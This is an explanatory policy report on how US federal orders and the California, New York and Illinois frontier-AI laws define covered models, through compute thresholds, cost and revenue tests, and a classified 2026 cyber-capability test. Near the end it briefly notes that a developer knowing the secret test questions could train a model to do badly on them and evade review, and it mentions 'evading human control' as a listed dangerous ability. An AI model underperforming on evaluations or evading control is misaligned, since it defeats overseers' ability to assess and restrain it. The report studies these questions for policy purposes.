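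President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that he did so as part of Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. A further order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

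Work on the definition probably doesn't explain why the rule was unfinished by then. BIS spent more than ten months on the proposal and did not change the compute threshold for general models. It revised the cluster conditions, which may have taken some of that time, but the interim thresholds remained available throughout.

### The first model above the line

According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its dataset trained with more than 10^26 operations was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch estimates that training it took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. If Grok 3 was the first, no released model crossed the general threshold in the nearly fifteen months the order was in force.

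The estimate for Grok 3 is well above the threshold, so the main risk is that Epoch missed an earlier model. The highest estimate for a model released before the revocation is 5 × 10^25 operations, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Epoch based that figure partly on benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the Gemini estimate is too low by that factor, the true figure is 1.1 × 10^26, just over the threshold. Epoch also has no figure for some products of late 2024, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's video generator Veo 2. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", but it cited Epoch's data, so this isn't independent confirmation. Epoch is probably right that Grok 3 was the first model over the threshold, though a company's own records could prove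 it wrong. Its finding applies only to the general threshold, not to the one for biological models.

The duty also covered planned training, so it could apply even though no model above the threshold had been released. A cluster that just met the order's hardware threshold, running at 40% of its maximum speed, would need a little over four months for 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and one twice as fast would need about two. xAI released Grok 3 about four weeks after the order was revoked, so it must have done much of the training while the order was in force.

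It is not publicly known whether xAI reported the training, because the Defense Production Act keeps such information confidential. Two gaps could have let it go unreported. The survey went out in January 2024 and may have missed plans that companies made later. The interim clause applied to a model that "was trained" above the threshold, so a lawyer could argue that it did not cover one still in training. The proposed rule would have closed both gaps. If it had been in force by October 2024, any company planning a run of that size before mid-April 2025 would have had to notify BIS.

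### The same number in an export rule

In its last week, the Biden administration used the 10^26 threshold again in a BIS export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published on 15 January 2025. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the control covered only closed models, not those whose weights anyone could download.

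Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May Commerce announced that it would not enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, quotes the department's description of the policies behind the rule as "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in May 2026. Commerce rescinded it through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the bureau never enforced the export rule. The rescission took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

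### Why the order was fragile

The duties ended because Trump revoked Biden's whole order, not because its definition was a stopgap. The order let the Commerce Department change the threshold, so the new administration could have fixed an objection to the threshold alone without revoking the order. The revocation also covered the order's work on critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, which didn't depend on the threshold. Commerce could still legally demand information through surveys under the Defense Production Act, but it was no longer instructed to do so for this purpose.

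The order's legal form made it easy to cancel, but a finished reporting rule might not have stayed in effect much longer. The export rule was a published regulation, and although its formal repeal took eighteen months from the announcement, the rule had no practical effect in that time. The 10^26 figure has lasted longer in state law, because California, New York and Illinois later copied it into statutes.

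The definition may also have contributed to the order's end. The compute threshold was probably too high to cover any model that had been released, and companies' reports to the government were confidential, so the order produced few results that the public could see or that anyone outside government could defend. A lower threshold would have covered GPT-4 and its competitors from the start. This probably would not have prevented the new president from revoking the order on his first day in office, but it would have given the government more information in the meantime.

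The order's reporting duties would have been in force for less time if the government had waited for a better definition. NIST's guidelines were due in late July 2024, and Commerce would still have needed a way to turn test results into a legal threshold. Even if Commerce had done so immediately, the duties would have lasted less than six months before the order was revoked, compared with almost twelve under the interim compute thresholds.

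The reporting duties ended just as the threshold was starting to matter. In May 2025, Epoch's median projection was that about ten notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2026, and around 30 by the start of 2027. The Commerce Department would eventually have had to raise the threshold to keep the list of covered models short, but at first it would have received advance notice of the country's most expensive training runs. Trump returned to the oversight of advanced models in 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the new order's tasks are similar to those in Biden's.

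## Frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced a California bill, SB 1047, that used the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's executive order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a model's size was the wrong test for deciding what to regulate. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold. New York and Illinois have since adopted California's definition.

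### How SB 1047 defined a covered model

SB 1047's duties applied to developers of "covered models". In the version of March 2024, a model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if its developer could expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much computing power in 2024. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, quotes Wiener's reasons for the 10^26 threshold. The largest existing models had been trained with about 10^25 operations, and testers had found warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities. Wiener therefore wanted developers to begin testing once they went well beyond that size, though a model above the threshold might still turn out to be harmless.

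The performance test would have extended the bill to smaller and smaller training runs without any amendment, because developers would need less computing power to match a 2024 model as training methods improved. The committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted, and concluded that the definition lacked clarity. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce also complained of uncertainty, and objected that small models can be more dangerous than large ones. Newsom later raised the same objection.

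In June Wiener replaced the performance test with a cost test, which a model had to meet in addition to the compute threshold. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Further amendments in June and August changed the rules for fine-tuned models and let a state agency update the compute figures.

| Version (2024) | Newly trained model | Fine-tuned model | Who could change the compute figures |
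|---|---|---|---|
| March | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | No separate threshold | The legislature |
| Early June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Separate from the original above 25% of its training compute | The legislature |
| Late June | The same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | A new Frontier Model Division, from 2027 |
| Final, August | The same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | The existing Government Operations Agency, from 2027 |

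The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called the June change "The Big Flip", because the bill would now cover less as time passed. The price of computing power falls, so $100 million buys a larger training run each year. Mowshowitz cited a rough estimate that 10^26 operations already cost about $70 million. At that price, the smallest run costing $100 million would be

10^26 × (100 ÷ 70) ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations,

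and if the price halved again, it would be 2.9 × 10^26. The agency could lower the compute threshold, but only the legislature could lower the cost threshold. Mowshowitz expected the practical loss to be small, because the leading developers would soon be spending far more than $100 million on a model.

The fine-tuning threshold determined when responsibility for a model passed from its original developer to the company that modified it. In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that the original developer could guarantee the model's safety up to that threshold. OpenAI has said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. If the threshold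 of 3 × 10^25 operations is 30% of the original training, the equivalent for GPT-4 would be 3.9 trillion tokens, almost 20 million times the 200,000 that can change a model's behaviour. The committee responded by letting the agency revise the threshold as evidence came in.

The $10 million minimum, added in August, protected people who made small modifications to open models, but it may also have created a gap. In the final text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a fine-tuned copy counted as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy whose safeguards someone had cheaply removed. This was probably a drafting error, since Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by one of the bill's sponsors, describes the minimum as protection for the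 person doing the fine-tuning. The original developer's safety plan still had to address the risk of later modifications.

No model known at the time met the definition. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out that Meta's largest open model, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold.

### Newsom's case against size

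The Senate gave the bill its final approval by 29 votes to 9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted that California should act before a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress, but gave three reasons for rejecting this bill:

- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.
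- It ignored how people use a model. A large model doing something trivial would face strict standards, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
- Rules should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and keep pace with the technology.

The first reason is strongest for biological models, because SB 1047 lacked the lower threshold that Biden's order set for them. The order would have required a developer to report a model trained on DNA with 10^24 operations, but the California bill would not have covered that model, even if it could help someone design a pathogen.

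Newsom's argument is weaker for general-purpose models, because the March version of the bill would have covered a smaller model that performed as well as a large one. Legislators removed that performance test after complaints that it was unclear and might apply to startups. So Newsom was objecting in part to a limit that Wiener had introduced to satisfy the bill's critics.

The second reason resembles the case that France, Germany and Italy made against EU rules for foundation models, and it has the same weakness. SB 1047 addressed events such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, and if somebody used AI to build one at home, regulators would have no regulated use to inspect.

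To keep pace with the technology, the bill required the Government Operations Agency to update the compute thresholds every year from 2027, considering the scientific literature and any models found likely to cause serious harm. Newsom did not mention this power. But the agency could not change the $100 million minimum cost, so if a cheaper model proved dangerous, the legislature would have had to amend the law to cover it.

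Supporters of compute thresholds replied that Newsom had mistaken the thresholds' purpose. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a two-stage system in which a threshold selects the models that developers must test, and the test results determine any restrictions. Without the first stage, every developer would have to pay for dangerous-capability tests, which many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford. The law review article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also argues for using compute as a filter, but accepts that a threshold needs regular updating, because improvements in algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute roughly every nine months.

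Using the threshold only to decide which models must be tested is a good answer to the objection that large models are often harmless, since a harmless model would only have to be tested. But a dangerous model below the threshold would never be tested.

Other supporters doubted Newsom's stated reason for the veto. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz argued that a broader bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed, and quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper asking whether anyone in California believed the stated reason. Both were angry at the veto and neither could know Newsom's motives, but some other evidence supports their doubts. At a technology conference that month, Newsom had said, "I want to maintain our dominance. I want to maintain our innovation" (Los Angeles Times, *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, 2024). Wiener told the broadcaster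 KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his while the bill was in the legislature. If the definition had been the main problem, Newsom's staff could have asked for a different one.

### Liability and the other objections

The bill imposed heavy duties on developers whose models met the definition. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down and write a detailed safety plan. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill prohibited release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. From 2026, it also required a yearly independent audit.

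California's attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If the compute cost $200 million, the maximum would be $20 million and then $60 million, before any damages. A developer couldn't use a contract to pass this liability on to its customers.

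Most of the industry's objections were about these duties. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August with seven main complaints. One was that the threshold was "arbitrary and shifting". The others were about criminal penalties, civil liability, damage to California's economy, vagueness, the shutdown requirement and unfairness to open models. The complaint about the threshold had some substance, because several startups the firm had invested in had raised well over $100 million to train models, so the cost test would not necessarily exclude them.

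Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was more sympathetic to the bill but identified much the same problem. In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) attributed the broad opposition largely to provisions that weren't essential to safety, above all the state's power to punish companies before any harm had occurred. It proposed keeping the compute and cost thresholds but letting an agency raise them. It also wanted companies to write their own safety plans and face liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

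Wiener accepted many of these suggestions in August. The amendments removed the threat of perjury charges, limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger, and replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar standard of "reasonable care". A week later, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It called the thresholds "extensively debated", but its remaining concerns were about audits, court orders before harm had occurred, and reporting deadlines.

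Other companies remained opposed. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. Eight California Democrats in Congress joined Google and others in opposing the bill, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). One of them, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom that it had "very little public safety benefit". Changing the definition could not have satisfied a company that objected to state regulation itself.

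### The California Report

Newsom asked the academics and policy specialists Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a study of how the state should govern generative AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from the study, was published in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill.

The paper did not reject compute thresholds. It called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and named training operations and numbers of users as possible measures. It recommended that legislators first decide what a policy is meant to achieve, since a threshold that suits a disclosure duty may not suit a requirement for outside assessment. It also recommended that they be able to change the threshold over time and replace the measure if it stops working.

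The report's own examples illustrate why that might be necessary. Bommasani and colleagues define frontier models as the most capable foundation models, and their list for March 2025 includes Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. By the usual approximation, it would pass 10^26 operations only after training on

10^26 ÷ (6 × 3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 520 trillion tokens,

or about 40 times the figure reported for GPT-4. It was almost certainly far below the threshold. Newsom was therefore right that a smaller model can be near the frontier, though being on the list doesn't make QwQ-32B dangerous.

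The report recommended greater transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents. These duties are lighter than those Newsom had vetoed, so a mistake in the definition would burden a company less.

### What changed in SB 53

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It places its main duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, instead of setting a minimum training cost. An earlier version set the revenue threshold at $100 million.

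Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a transparency report for each model they release. Developers that meet only the compute threshold must publish a shorter report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stresses that the bill sets no standard for the contents of these documents. A company has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks.

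| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Money test | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Updating the definition | A state agency, every year from 2027 | Yearly review, but only the legislature can change it |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer decides the contents and publishes them |
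| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No general prohibition |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |

If Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because of its definition, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. SB 53's definition also leaves out small, specialised models and covers large ones regardless of where people use them. It is harder to update as the technology changes, because the Department of Technology can only advise the legislature to change it, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute figures itself.

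The duties changed much more than the definition. SB 53 dropped the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the audits, three of the provisions companies had fought hardest. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not. Its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is the one Anthropic requested in July 2024.

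The comparison is imperfect because other things changed during the year. Newsom now had a report that accepted thresholds as necessary, and xAI had released Grok 3, the first model known to exceed the threshold. The revenue test also changed the law's scope. A startup that raises $300 million and spends it on one model has little or no revenue, so SB 53 exempts it from the heavier duties, while SB 1047 would not have. This addressed one of Andreessen Horowitz's complaints about the threshold, but it made the law depend even less on a model's actual risks, the opposite of what Newsom had asked for in his veto message.

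More likely, the duties were the main obstacle and also made people care more about the definition. A company has much more reason to fight over an imprecise threshold if crossing it could lead to a lawsuit or a ban on release than if it would only have to publish a document.

SB 1047 would ordinarily have taken effect on 1 January 2025, a year before SB 53 did, so the veto delayed California's requirement for published safety plans by about a year. It made less difference to penalties for actual harm, which SB 1047 would not have introduced until January 2026. The loss of the audits and the ban on risky releases weakened oversight more than the delay did, because SB 53 did not restore them.

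### New York's two definitions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Its compute threshold was similar to SB 1047's, and it had the same $100 million minimum for training costs. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs. A distilled model can have much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

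Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 replaced its definition with California's. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) notes that the amendments removed the cost minimum and the coverage of distilled models.

A hypothetical company has $2 billion in revenue and pays $70 million for every 10^26 operations. It trains a large model, then uses that model's answers to train a small one. Later it trains a third model from scratch.

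| Model | Operations | Cost | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 3 × 10^26 | $210 million | In | In |
| Small model distilled from it | 2 × 10^25 | $14 million | In, as a distilled model | Out |
| Third model | 1.2 × 10^26 | $84 million | Out, because it cost too little | In |

The amendments therefore narrowed the definition in one way and widened it in another. The third model shows the benefit of dropping the cost minimum, because that minimum would have excluded more models each year as computing became cheaper.

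Losing coverage of the small model is more serious. The company must still publish a safety framework because of its large model, but it could keep that model for internal use and sell only the small one. Its customers would then be using a model outside the definition, even if it had inherited a dangerous ability such as finding software flaws. The first text would have covered the small model because of its origin.

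Because New York matched California's wording, a developer can classify each model once for both states. New York could have kept this advantage and still covered distilled models by adding a sentence to California's definition. New York's law does differ from SB 53 in some respects. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state has already opened a register for these developers.

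### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois adopted the same definition of a frontier model in SB 315, which became law in July 2026. The state went further than California on enforcement. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have required them.

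| Bill | Proposed | Signed | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 legislative session | July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Illinois added audits without first finding a better way to identify dangerous models, which is further evidence that a legislature can attach stronger duties to the compute definition. The audits may also have an effect outside the state, because the leading developers sell the same models across the country and an audit for Illinois will examine safety practices that also protect people in California.

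The three states now also share the definition's weaknesses. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection that more than 200 notable models will have passed the threshold of 10^26 operations by 2030. The revenue test will exempt many of their developers from the heavier duties, but it won't separate a large company's dangerous models from its harmless ones. If one state raises the threshold or covers distilled models again, developers will face more than one definition unless the other two do the same.

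## The 2026 US executive order and its classified capability test

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It uses a capability threshold instead of the compute thresholds in Biden's order and the state laws. The government asks to see a model before release if the model is good enough at hacking. National security officials had sixty days to set the threshold, which they have kept secret.

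### Mythos and the May draft

The administration had spent its first year removing rules on AI. It began to change course in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and patch weaknesses in their own software. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, 50 organisations had access, and the White House opposed a plan to add 70 more, citing national security and questioning whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

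Officials considered several responses over the next few weeks. Under one plan, the Pentagon would have tested models before federal, state and local governments used them (Axios, *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department also signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

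On 20 May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that under a draft executive order, developers would voluntarily share "covered frontier models" with the government at least 90 days before public release. Trump withdrew a draft the next day, according to the opinion site American Courant. Work on the order continued, since a list of government records described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) includes a seven-page draft dated 24 May. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the 90 days to a maximum of 30.

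The cut may be smaller than it looks, because the May draft counted back from public release, while the final order counts back from release to "other trusted partners", the organisations that get a model early. If a developer gave its partners the model a month before the public launch, the government could first see it about 60 days before the launch.

Axios described an administration divided over how far to restrain AI. Its account doesn't mention a dispute over which models to cover, and the draft left that question to a later government review. The definition therefore probably contributed little to the twelve-day delay between the withdrawal and the signing.

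### How Section 3 works

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, sets up the scheme in five steps:

1. The Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security develop a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director must first consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director in the White House.
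3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners. Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply during that time.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

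The agencies had until 1 August to set up the tests and the voluntary framework, which covers the last three steps. Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

As the Congressional Research Service points out, the order does not define "covered frontier model". It only sets a procedure for deciding which models qualify. This gives the agencies unusually broad power to update what the term covers, because they can keep changing the tests and the threshold without consulting the public or publishing the result.

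The procedure is also narrow because it considers only cyber capability. Biden's order also listed helping with biological weapons and evading human control as examples of dangerous abilities. Under the 2026 order, a model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

### Export controls on two named models

On 12 June, ten days after the signing and seven weeks before the threshold was due, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The controls came in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Axios. They did not depend on any general definition of a dangerous model.

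The controls barred foreigners from using the models, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called "chaotic". Anthropic withdrew the models from all its customers, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign. The government then eased the controls for an undisclosed group of trusted partners and lifted them entirely on 30 June, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials worked with Anthropic in the meantime to strengthen the models' security.

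Naming the models let the government act quickly. Nobody could dispute which products the controls covered, and Anthropic couldn't escape them by arguing that a model fell just below some threshold. If the models were as dangerous as officials feared, waiting for the August definition would have left them in public use for seven more weeks.

But the government treated similar models differently. The digital-rights group EFF argues that nothing about Mythos was dangerous enough to justify special controls, and that other models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary scheme. EFF may be underestimating Mythos, but if hacking ability was the reason for the controls, they should have applied to every model with that ability. A general definition would have made it harder for officials to single out one company, or at least obliged them to explain why they had.

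The lack of warning also harmed Anthropic's customers. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, a Tech Policy Press article by policy consultant De Mooy (2026), describes a nineteen-day shutdown in which businesses discovered that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier. Legion, an American legal software company with Canadian staff, sued the government and called the harm to its business "existential".

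Other developers had to guess what the government would accept. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The general release followed on 9 July. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

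### What leaked about the framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been finished by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. White House staff went through the framework with a larger group of companies the next day, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

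People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in August, reports that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download.

This description differs slightly from the 2026 order. "National security risks" could include biological weapons as well as hacking, and the order, unlike the description, makes no exception for open models. The table compares the description and the order with the compute threshold used in Biden's order and the state laws. It assumes that a model described as expert at hacking would pass the NSA's threshold.

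| Hypothetical model | More than 10^26 operations | Cyber test in the order | Framework as leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, 3 × 10^26 operations, expert at hacking | In | In | In |
| Closed model, 10^25 operations, specialised and expert at hacking | Out | In | In, if officials consider it state of the art |
| Closed model, 3 × 10^26 operations, poor at hacking but able to help make a biological weapon | In | Out | Arguable |
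| Open model, 3 × 10^26 operations, expert at hacking | In | In | Out |

The second row shows the advantage of testing for capability, since the compute threshold misses a small model built for hacking. Newsom had this kind of model in mind when he vetoed SB 1047.

The exclusion in the last row is harder to defend. A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall copies of an open one. A review before release is therefore more useful for open models. Joseph Hoefer, a policy adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), argues that a voluntary scheme was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. This holds for Chinese developers, who have little reason to cooperate with the US government, but it doesn't explain why the framework leaves out American open models.

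The government has not published a list of participants. Forlini names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies at the August meeting. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds Google and describes all six as taking part in the process. But going to a meeting doesn't commit a company to submit its models. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that in late August the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. If the agency gets access to "all" models, as the headline says it wants, the threshold will matter much less.

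### The lawsuit over the text

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the framework. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

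In a letter of 30 October, the government said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny reports that one is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited three exemptions to withhold that document, including the one for classified information, and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

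The claim that the document is classified seems to conflict with the White House's position in August. The order classifies the tests but not the framework, and the official who spoke to Axios defended keeping the framework private by saying that the White House would not "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified. The government may have classified some of the text since then, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely.

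In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of covered models as unknown to the public. The government does not appear to have released the framework, or any criterion in it, by early December.

### Licensing in practice

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only, because the government decides what standards the most capable models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but thinks the steps together amount to one. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose its products. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

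Critics who usually favour lighter regulation reached much the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto system of involuntary preapproval and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

The opposite view has some legal support. The order invokes no statute that would allow compulsory licensing, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, predicts that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose licensing without such a statute. But the June controls rested on a separate power over exports, and a company that fears losing its product for several weeks may cooperate without waiting for a court to rule.

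Conner's description fits what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July. Its accuracy since August is harder to judge because the public doesn't know whether the government has asked any company to hold back a model under the finished framework, or whether any company has refused.

Conner also fears that officials could use this discretion to reward friends and punish critics. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since earlier in the year over the department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". Conner concedes that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too. Because no test has been published, outsiders can't tell whether the government acted because of the model's capabilities or because of its dispute with Anthropic.

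### Secret tests and a public screen

If releasing a powerful model without review could lead to export controls, a developer needs to know in advance whether its model is covered. Not knowing would matter little if the scheme were entirely voluntary. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the model will be subject to review.

A developer can in principle ask whether its model crosses the capability threshold. But *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that only selected companies have seen the document explaining how to ask, and that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. Researchers at large companies may not know whether the model they are training crosses the threshold either, because, as *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*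 points out, most staff at AI developers have no security clearance.

More than two dozen organisations wrote to Trump in September asking him to make the framework public. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warns that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right.

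There are good reasons to keep some of the process secret. A realistic test of hacking ability might use unpatched software flaws, so publishing it would help attackers. A developer that knew the questions could also train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. The White House has argued that some secrecy about the evaluation is legitimate, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, and both De Mooy and the coalition accept that some details should stay confidential. These reasons justify hiding the test questions and perhaps the exact pass mark, but not which kinds of ability count, how long a review can last or how a developer can challenge the result.

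De Mooy proposes keeping the tests classified but adding a public screen, based on computing power or capability, to identify the models to be tested. Export rules have worked this way for decades. The government published thresholds for encryption key length and computer hardware performance so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its own assessment methods secret.

The government might announce that it wants to review any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or any model above a certain score on a public hacking benchmark. A developer could check the first condition before training and the second soon after. The NSA would then run its classified tests on models that met either condition. A harmless model that met one would be delayed by at most 30 days.

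Like any compute threshold, the screen could still miss a dangerous model that falls below it. De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk", and so proposes updating the criteria and checking for large changes after training. De Mooy would also let a developer release its model when the review period ends, unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

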